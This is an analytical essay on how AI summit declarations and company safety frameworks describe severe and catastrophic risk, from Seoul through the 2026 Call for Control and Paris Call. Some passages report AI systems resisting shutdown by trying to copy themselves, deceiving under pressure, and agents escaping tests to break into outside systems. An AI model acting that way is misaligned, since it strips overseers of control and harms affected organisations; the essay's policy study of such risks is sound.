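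The scope is also loose. The commitments cover only frontier models, which are defined, as at Bletchley, relative to the most advanced models, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it had promised nothing about its current products. The threshold provisions mention no particular danger, such as biological weapons or evading oversight. Signatories seem to have had different dangers in mind. When the UK government announced the commitments, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that presented "extreme risks". Aidan Gomez, the head of the developer Cohere, was encouraged that Britain and the industry had increasingly focused on misinformation, data security and bias.

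Cohere's later framework follows its chief executive's emphasis. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, lists the framework's main concerns as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) records that Cohere explicitly left out autonomy and self-replication because it found the research on them immature. The ministers had listed autonomous replication as a possible severe risk the day after Cohere made its commitments, but those commitments did not require Cohere to agree with them.

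"Intolerable" is just as open to interpretation. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found no common definition or scale for it and wrote their own. Their definition covers severe harm to public safety, as well as inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". An earlier draft, from November 2024, covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. The team widened the definition within three months, after workshops with experts from industry, government and civil society, and both versions are consistent with the commitments.

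Companies may also choose what to measure. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold:

- A *compute threshold* is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but they consider it a very poor guide to danger.
- A *capability threshold* is something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a toxin.
- A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself.

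Older industries rely heavily on risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base its decisions mainly on those capability thresholds.

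Capability thresholds are a slightly awkward fit for the commitments because a safeguard can lower the risk from a model without removing the capability. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents, for example, may still contain the information needed to make them. A promise to keep residual risk below a capability threshold therefore only makes sense if the company can translate a level of capability into a level of risk.

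### One capability, two thresholds

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show how much freedom this leaves. Each has built a model that can help a novice make a biological agent. To measure how much it helps, each company asks volunteers with a basic science education to attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work. Of every 100 volunteers, 4 succeed with only a web search and 12 succeed with either model, so each model raises the success rate by 8 percentage points.

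Alder has set its threshold at a gain of 5 points and Birch at 20. Both have consulted their governments, explained their reasoning and published examples.

Alder's model exceeds its threshold. The company adds a filter and repeats the test. This time 7 in 100 volunteers succeed, a gain of only 3 points, so Alder may release the model. If the volunteers had learned to trick the filter and 11 in 100 had succeeded, Alder would have had to find a better safeguard or keep the model off the market. Birch's model is well below its threshold, so Birch can release it with no filter, and both companies have complied.

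The difference between them is clearer in expected deaths. If ten people a year try to make the agent, one in ten of those who succeed carries out an attack, and an attack kills 50 people on average, then each percentage point of help adds 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.5 expected deaths a year. Alder's threshold amounts to accepting 2.5 extra deaths a year and Birch's to accepting 10. Neither company has published such a figure, and perhaps neither has calculated one. Raman and colleagues make the same point, writing that capability evaluations "encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways".

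If both companies had followed the advice of Koessler and colleagues and agreed to accept no more than 2 expected deaths a year, the same arithmetic would give each of them a threshold of 4 points, and both models would need safeguards. This consistency is the main attraction of starting from risk. But Birch might answer that only two people a year would attempt such a thing. Each point of help would then add 0.1 expected deaths, and a limit of 2 deaths would give Birch's existing 20-point threshold. Koessler and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

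Real frameworks differ at least as much. METR's comparison quotes the thresholds that companies had set by December 2025 for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and in some cases nuclear or radiological ones.

| Company | Whom the model would help | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
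| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
| Amazon | Non-experts | Help beyond public research and existing tools that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| xAI | Not specified | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |

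OpenAI compares its models with a fixed 2021 baseline, whereas Amazon's baseline changes as publicly available tools improve. The same model then offers less help beyond those tools, so a model that crosses Amazon's threshold this year might not cross it next year. Raman and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with those already available could let the total risk grow exponentially. xAI's test measures something different, since even a very knowledgeable model passes if it refuses to answer. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the word "severe", which the company does not define, as Stelling and colleagues note.

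Companies are even vaguer about models evading oversight. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models "exploratory and intended for illustration only". For loss of control, xAI requires a model to lie less than half the time on a benchmark that tests whether pressure makes it dishonest. That threshold is measurable, as the commitments require, but it's hard to see why a model that lies 45% of the time under pressure should count as safe.

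A company can also move its threshold. The signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped a rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk and said it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger. It said it would also consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, had asked in Seoul for thresholds that work across companies and countries. But according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had published a universally accepted set as of January 2026.

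### Is "severe" weaker than "catastrophic"?

In ordinary English, "severe" is weaker than "catastrophic": a severe storm is less destructive than a catastrophic one. The stronger word was also available, since 25 of the 27 countries behind the Ministerial Statement had accepted it at Bletchley six months earlier. Governments recognised the possibility of an AI catastrophe in the Bletchley Declaration, but not in any Seoul text. However, the ministers praised the "achievements" of Bletchley and withdrew nothing, so dropping the word does not amount to denying the danger.

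The Seoul documents were arguably stronger than the Bletchley declaration because they describe risks that can be tested. A laboratory can test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen or tries to copy itself without permission, even if people disagree about what result should count, but nobody can test a model for its "potential for" catastrophic harm. The companies at Seoul also promised not to develop or deploy models in certain circumstances, which no government had done at Bletchley. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this promise as a "strong pre-commitment" that puts emergency prevention ahead of commercial pressure.

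*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) groups both Seoul texts with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which is too generous. Those treaties prohibit the weapons outright, whereas the commitments let a developer proceed with a dangerous model once it judges that it has mitigated the risk enough. Only the last resort in the commitments resembles a ban. The commitments also specify no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, as Joseph Thacker of the security firm AppOmni pointed out in the TechRepublic report.

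The larger weakness in the case for Seoul is that its two advantages belong to different documents. The ministers named dangerous capabilities but attached no consequence to them, while the companies attached a consequence without naming any capabilities. A reader could combine the texts into a rule against releasing a model that would help terrorists obtain a plague, but no government or company signed such a rule. The Ministerial Statement is a more useful guide than the Bletchley Declaration to what officials should look for in a model, but it makes a weaker statement about how severe the harm could be.

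The two adjectives also describe different things, since the governments at Bletchley wrote of catastrophic *harm* and the ministers at Seoul wrote of severe *risks*. Severe risks might therefore include a high chance of a lesser harm but not a remote chance of catastrophic harm.

Companies and lawmakers who later put numbers on these words did not keep them in the order that ordinary English suggests.

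| Source | Term | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe harm | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion |
| METR's template for company policies | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars |
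| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at about the same death toll as METR's template uses for "catastrophic" risks, but at a far greater economic cost. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower threshold. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company's practices meet new legal requirements, including California's, and its figures for severe harm closely follow those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. All these figures are more recent than the Seoul summit, so they cannot show what the ministers had in mind. But they make it hard to infer the scale of harm from the word "severe" or "catastrophic" alone, because an accident that killed 60 people could meet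 California's test for a catastrophe and still fall far short of the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's main policy.

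## How to read declarations that leave catastrophe out: Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

At Seoul, governments wrote of "severe" risks rather than catastrophic harm. In Paris and New Delhi, they used no harm term. Governments leave things out of joint texts for many reasons, so the omission does not by itself show that they changed their minds.

A government can withdraw an earlier warning, refer back to it or ignore it. Suppose a town council warned after a 2023 inspection that a dam might burst. Two years later, it could withdraw the warning by announcing that engineers had found the dam sound. It could instead praise the earlier inspection and move on to fishing rights, or write about fishing rights alone. The announcement would show that the council now thinks residents are safe, but the other two statements would not.

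Leaving catastrophe out of a declaration is stronger evidence that governments have stopped worrying about it if worried governments would probably have mentioned it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a reader thinks it equally likely that a group of governments still takes AI catastrophe seriously and that it has stopped. If worried governments would mention the danger 80% of the time and unworried ones 10% of the time, an omission lowers the chance that they are still worried from 50% to 18% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9)). But if a host who dislikes the subject controls the draft, worried governments might get a mention only 30% of the time, and an omission then lowers the chance only to 44% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9)). The strength of the evidence therefore depends on who wrote the draft and what the meeting was for.

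There was a specific reason to expect the Paris declaration to mention catastrophic harm, because the ministers at Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit. There was no such deadline for New Delhi.

### The Paris Statement

The word "risks" appears once in the Paris Statement, in the fifth paragraph, where the participants promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". *Information integrity* means, roughly, that people can find accurate information and tell it from fakes. The participants also mention digital divides, market concentration, energy use and effects on jobs, but they don't say how bad any of these could become. They don't mention weapons or loss of control, and they set no thresholds.

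In the same paragraph, the participants "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which they call essential to cooperation on AI safety, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". A government can praise a meeting without endorsing everything its participants concluded. The participants used stronger wording one paragraph earlier, where they "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, but they reaffirmed nothing from Bletchley or Seoul.

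Australia's Department of Industry (2025) nevertheless said that the statement "builds on the work" of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. *Leaked*, from the news site Transformer, criticised the draft for failing to build on any earlier commitment. Australia's description is generous, because the participants acknowledged the earlier work but added nothing to it on severe risks. They also neither delivered the threshold proposals nor set a new date for them.

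Of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also signed the Paris Statement, including China, India and France. They did not retract their Bletchley statement about catastrophic harm by signing in Paris, but the Paris Statement is not evidence that they still believed it.

Counting words is a poor substitute for reading these passages. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, six in the Paris Statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration. The Paris count reaches six only if it includes the word "safe", and one of the six is in the name of the Bletchley summit.

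### What changed between the Paris drafts

The European Commission showed EU governments drafts of the statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). On 4 February the Commission submitted a final version, revised after their comments. Transformer had meanwhile published the full text of a draft dated 30 January, which can be compared with the copy the Council circulated on 7 February and with the adopted text.

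| Passage | Draft of 30 January | Copy of 7 February | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks, and the earlier summits | One paragraph, naming only information integrity | Identical | Identical |
| Participants | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "Over 100 countries" |
| Work on AI governance elsewhere | Participants take note of it | Participants "have worked towards a mapping" of it | Participants take note of it |
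| Founders of the public-interest AI platform | Not named | Not named | Nine countries named |

Negotiators were still changing the statement in the last days of negotiation, and even restored the January wording of one sentence, but they did not change the paragraph on risk. The decision to leave catastrophe out was therefore made at least eleven days before the summit opened.

This matters for the common explanation that the United States had the subject removed. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, recalled a report in the Times that the US had insisted on no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, lists the same three American objections. But the adopted text refers to the UN several times and has a passage on energy and the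 environment. If the reports are right, the French hosts refused the demands about the UN and the environment, and the January draft already left out existential risk.

American officials could have raised the issue earlier, since the Trump administration took office on 20 January. Comparing the drafts of 14 and 21 January would show whether negotiators deleted a passage on extreme risk around then. But France could have left the subject out without American pressure, because its own summit envoy doubted that the risk was real.

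Another explanation is that a large group of governments can agree only on something bland. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Euronews (2025) that finding the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes". France had made agreement harder by hosting a larger summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* contrasts Bletchley's 100 participants from about 30 countries with more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris. The difficulty of reaching agreement could explain why the governments did not strengthen the draft, but France still chose what to put in it.

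### The New Delhi Declaration

In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), the governments came closest to discussing AI risk in a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". They wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of secure AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", "technical solutions" and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They welcomed a voluntary Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

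The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" appear nowhere in the declaration. The phrase "potential security aspects" is vague because it does not specify whose security is at stake or what threatens it. In computing, *security* usually means protection against deliberate attackers. That would cover the theft of a model, but not obviously a model that evades its operators because its training went wrong.

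The proposed response is equally limited. Companies would act voluntarily, and engineers would supply technical fixes. The governments did not ask anyone to test models for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model that failed. The phrase "appropriate policy frameworks" could include a strict law, but an endorser with no AI law could also claim to be following the declaration.

Readers can easily read too much into this passage. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), described a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to "devastating new pathogens". The reporter added these examples, none of which the governments mentioned.

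The governments also did not mention the earlier AI summits, although they promised to complement "existing international and other initiatives", a phrase broad enough to include Bletchley. All 28 Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. The absence of governments that had once accepted the word therefore cannot explain why the text omits catastrophe, although dozens of new parties also had to agree to it.

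The wording was settled before the summit, as it had been in Paris. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces the revised draft that the secretariat sent to EU delegations on 10 February, and the security passage in that draft is identical to the adopted one. Later changes were minor, such as correcting "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and removing a placeholder for the number of countries. India published the declaration a day later than expected because, its government said, it was collecting more signatures.

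The February draft is marked "revised", so there must have been an earlier one, and the text could have changed substantially between the two. The names of India's own initiatives suggest that it did. Singh and colleagues report that the summit had a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", which proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluating systems in developing countries. The declaration has "Secure and Trusted AI" and a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose. Someone apparently removed "safe" and "safety" from the names by 10 February. The earlier draft might show whether a passage on risk was also removed.

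### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Despite the similar title, these have little in common with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, in which companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to release a model. The New Delhi commitments contain two promises about how people use AI and how well it works for them.

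The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*, the findings are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* mentions "mitigating risks" as one aim of this research, but these are the risks of economic change.

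They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures, especially under-represented ones. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed this as the first commitment of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy. This matters because a company that tests only in English won't notice if its chatbot gives sound medical advice in English but dangerous advice in Hausa.

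Neither promise deals directly with severe harm. The language tests could help indirectly, for example by revealing that a model refuses to explain nerve agents in English but answers in Nepali. But the companies did not promise to look for such failures, or to do anything in particular if they found one. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) nonetheless puts the two promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", which could mislead a reader who knows the Seoul text.

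Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed both the Seoul and the New Delhi commitments. The New Delhi commitments do not replace the Seoul ones, so the companies' earlier promises on severe risks still apply.

### The hosts' reasons

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, wanted a broader conversation than the one at Bletchley. The News quoted her as saying "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", because AI also offered a "very real opportunity". But she also said in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" while helping AI develop towards good outcomes.

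She was much more sceptical about catastrophe. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", but her remarks were a little narrower. She told an interviewer before the summit that there was no evidence "today" of the risk that an AI system would escape human control, and that late 2023 had been "a bit of a science fiction moment". The organisers were blunter in Paris. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that the opening address dismissed existential risk in the same terms.

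Even the narrow version of her claim was debatable. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had reported that leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. This was evidence of the disposition that an escape would require, though not that a model could escape in practice, since the attempts failed and the researchers had built the scenario to provoke them. The case for scepticism has weakened since then. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, pointed to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" in an interview with UN News (2026) and said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm.

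French doubts also predated the summit. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment noted that France had signed declarations about grave threats from AI while playing those threats down at home. A government commission co-chaired by Bouverot had treated the risks largely as hype, and suggested that people were using them to justify rules that would keep out new competitors and leave the market to a few large American companies. The same concern about market power appears in the Paris Statement, which lists "avoiding market concentration" as a priority. France accepted "catastrophic" in 2023 as one of 28 countries but left the word out when it was writing the draft, which shows that a country may sign such language with little conviction.

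Some academics and commentators supported the change because they thought "AI safety" had crowded out other problems. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, called the shift away from AI safety "welcome", though the summit still disappointed them. A commentator at Tech Policy Press argued that politicians had adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them.

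The Paris Statement also does little about present harms, which weakens this defence. On jobs and energy, the participants agreed mainly to study the effects through "observatories" and share what they learned. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of current harms "notably muted". If the hosts had left catastrophe out to make room for discrimination, surveillance or fraud, the statement would probably include some promises on those subjects.

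India made a different argument, about access. The New Delhi declaration opens with the principle "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and most of its text covers computing resources, skills, scientific research and the spread of useful applications. Nolan reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. India generates nearly a fifth of the world's data but has only about 3% of global data-centre capacity, according to Singh and colleagues. For a health minister in a country with no frontier developer, a declaration on frontier models mostly concerns other countries' companies, whereas a cheap diagnostic tool could save lives within the year.

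Singh and colleagues add that rules written by the leading AI countries could entrench those countries' advantage. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) likewise attributes the new emphasis to a widespread fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit local needs.

These are good reasons to put access in a declaration, but they don't justify leaving catastrophe out. An epidemic engineered with AI would spread to countries without data centres, and poor countries would have fewer hospital beds for the victims. Indian experts evidently saw no conflict between access and safety, since their proposed AI Safety Commons would have given developing countries the means to test models themselves. At the Paris summit, which he co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had also called for "governance and standards" to manage the risks of AI, as The Wire reported.

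### What the critics wanted instead

Safety groups objected to what governments had left out. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, told Transformer that the Paris draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, complained that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

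At least one critic supported parts of the text. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, welcomed the observatory on AI's energy use and called the public-interest platform "promising", but he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

The organisers had also left the Seoul process out of the event itself. Several companies had written the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but the official programme did not cover the frameworks. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on them in hotels around Paris. He concluded that the hosts had "excised" the discussion of risk rather than given it a lower priority.

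Much the same happened in New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome. The experts who attended were plainly still worried, and some of the officials probably were too, so a summit's declaration is not a reliable guide to its mood.

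A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, published *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026). It argued that voluntary promises, including the Seoul commitments, "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It also faulted the earlier summits for concentrating on "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and neglecting labour, competition and children's safety online.

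They were also sceptical of the access argument. They thought many developing countries were offering their populations to AI companies as a source of customers and data, which might make these countries more dependent on those companies rather than less. After the summit Amba Kak, one of the institute's directors, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises" and that its wide support, especially from the US, showed that the industry approved of it.

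ControlAI and AI Now, often quoted together as critics of the same declarations, want different things. Adding "serious, even catastrophic, harm" to the New Delhi text, with no other change, would have given safety groups such as ControlAI part of what they asked for, but it would not have addressed AI Now's complaint about the lack of enforceable rules. Both ControlAI and AI Now would have welcomed binding obligations on companies.

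Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about loss of control, was more forgiving than either. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to create binding law.

### Why the United States and Britain refused one text and endorsed the other

A spokesperson said that the British government agreed with much of the Paris Statement but refused to sign because it felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. It said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’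 concerns* (2025).

When Lord Effingham asked about the decision in the House of Lords five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) replied by letter in almost the same words. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Britain complained that the statement was too weak on security. That is consistent with wanting a warning about catastrophe, and Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But neither the spokesperson nor Twycross mentioned catastrophe or loss of control, so there is little basis for claiming that Britain refused to sign because the statement left catastrophe out. Observers at the time disagreed about the motive. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal as pragmatic and as a chance to stay close to American partners, while Michael Birtwistle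 of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

The United States gave no official reason for not signing the Paris declaration, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". CSIS reported that American officials disliked the declaration's references to multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These accounts are plausible, but they are best described as reported objections rather than the stated American position. They suggest that leaving catastrophe out was not enough to win American support.

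The American delegation still opposed global rules in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, declared that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He called the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" a positive development, though perhaps only a cosmetic one. He also argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The French commission and the Indian hosts had argued similarly about rules made elsewhere.

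He did not explain in that speech why the US would endorse the declaration. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept international cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration's few pages, which supports this. The US also had reasons to please its host. During the summit it signed a bilateral AI declaration with India, and India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

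The British endorsement is harder to explain. Britain had refused the Paris Statement partly because it did not do enough on national security. A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose main statement on security is that "potential security aspects" deserve more study, so stronger security language can hardly explain the change.

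## How the 2026 calls for control of frontier AI describe the danger

A group of national leaders issued the Call for Control seven months after the New Delhi summit, and governments and companies jointly issued the Paris Call in November. Both describe what AI systems might do wrong more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration did, but neither uses the word "catastrophic".

A warning can give the cause of a harm, its size, or both. You can't work out one from the other. If a mechanic reports that a lorry's brakes may fail, the lorry might roll into a hedge or kill forty people. If the police warn that a lorry could kill forty people, the cause might be failed brakes or a driver who aims it at a crowd. When signatories give only a cause, the reader has to check the rest of the text for a term that describes how bad the consequences could be. Stronger remarks that the signatories made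 in speeches can't be used instead, because they did not sign those remarks.

### The Call for Control

In the Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders wrote that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". The Bletchley governments described a range of harm from "serious" to "catastrophic", but the Call for Control omits "catastrophic". Its wording is firmer in saying that the risks exist now, whereas the Bletchley governments wrote of a "potential for" harm and the Seoul ministers of risks that "could" arise. The 2026 leaders weakened this claim by adding "if not appropriately managed", which implies that good management would deal with the danger.

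As evidence, the leaders also wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards in testing and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They named no company, but the incidents they meant are fairly clear. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to The Next Web's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). In May, OpenAI agents had also played a part in an incident at RubyGems, a library of software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached outside systems during similar tests.

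The earlier declarations described the risks of frontier models as things that might happen. The 2026 calls cite break-ins, and a sceptic can check whether those happened. The break-ins are weaker evidence of how bad the harm could get, because the leaders did not say what damage followed. An intrusion that badly disrupts a company for a week shows that safeguards failed, but people can still disagree about whether a similar failure could ever kill anyone.

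The leaders then passed on a warning from "leading scientists and executives" that the pace of development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had given a much stronger warning in 2023, when they endorsed the statement on extinction. The Call mentions the experts' worry about speed but does not say what they feared would happen.

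The central demand is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". "Remain" assumes that people already have control, but the break-ins three paragraphs earlier cast doubt on that. The demand also covers only part of the danger. If a cult uses a model to help it grow a pathogen, and the model follows its instructions, the model is still under human direction. The leaders did not mention misuse, terrorists or weapons, so their description is narrower than Bletchley's in this respect. They partly made up for this by requiring that AI be used "in line with international law", which prohibits biological weapons.

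They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Because the trigger would be a capability rather than a harm, such as fifty deaths in one incident, states could meet before anyone was hurt. For example, if the threshold were the ability to break into a well-defended hospital network without human help, a laboratory could detect that ability in a test, and the institution could call governments together the same week.

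The leaders did not specify which capabilities would count, who would measure them or what states would do once they had met. A government could attend and express concern without changing anything. The companies at Seoul had at least promised to withhold a model in the extreme case.

### The Paris Call

The signatories of the Paris Call gave a fuller list of causes. In the version the Dutch government published, they promise a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with "particular focus" on two kinds of danger. The first is "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). This is broader than the misuse ministers called a severe risk at Seoul, which involved only chemical and biological weapons. The second is "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

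*Autonomy* here means that a system carries out longer tasks with fewer people approving each step, and *misalignment* means that its behaviour departs from what people want. Either can occur without the other. An accounting agent that works unsupervised may do what its owner intended. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned but can do little on its own. The combination is more worrying, because a system with the wrong aim then has the time and means to act on it. The signatories wrote "or", so their wording covers a well-aligned agent that makes a disastrous mistake as well as an agent that resists correction.

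Before this, no government declaration in the series had contained the phrase "loss of control". The Bletchley governments wrote of "issues of control", and the Seoul ministers described models that might "evade human oversight". The signatories did not define "loss of control", but they applied it to frontier models generally and did not call it hypothetical.

The Paris Call has three harm terms, all outside the passage that lists these dangers.

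The phrase "serious harm" appears in a passage on sharing information, where the signatories say they want timely reports of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The word "other" implies that a control incident is itself a precursor, or early sign, of something worse. This is the nearest the signatories came to linking loss of control with an outcome. Under this wording, a break-in like July's would be a warning of serious harm rather than the harm itself.

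"Large-scale damages" appears in a paragraph where policy makers recognise the need to clarify who is legally responsible for such damages, including across borders. It is the only one of the three phrases that refers directly to size. In legal English, "damages" usually means money that a court awards, and the harm itself is called "damage". The English may be a literal translation of the French *dommages*, which can mean either. The paragraph would cover both a cyberattack that kills hospital patients and one that costs ten thousand shops a week's trade.

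The signatories want rapid alerts to prevent "cascading systemic risks". A risk is systemic when it threatens a whole connected system, such as banking, and it cascades when one failure sets off the next. An AI agent might disable a cloud provider, causing hospitals to lose their records and card payments to stop. The phrase describes how harm spreads but not how far it would spread before someone stopped it. The signatories did not mention the EU AI Act's legal definition of systemic risk.

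Nine governments recognised loss of control as a risk and treated control incidents as possible signs of serious harm. They did not warn of an AI catastrophe, though their wording does not exclude one.

### What the leaders of the G7 said at Evian

The Paris Call also lists earlier efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". In the Élysée version, these include the Hiroshima process (a G7 initiative on advanced AI that began in 2023), the companies' Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting at Evian, a meeting of the UN Security Council, and the Call for Control. The Bletchley Declaration is not on the list, so the Paris Call cannot be read as adopting the word "catastrophic" by reference.

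The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France on 15–17 June 2026. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mostly about trade and energy. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss "emerging opportunities and potential risks", and ask cybersecurity experts to share information. They do not describe any outcome, and "potential risks" is about as weak a phrase as they could have used, since a risk is already only a possibility.

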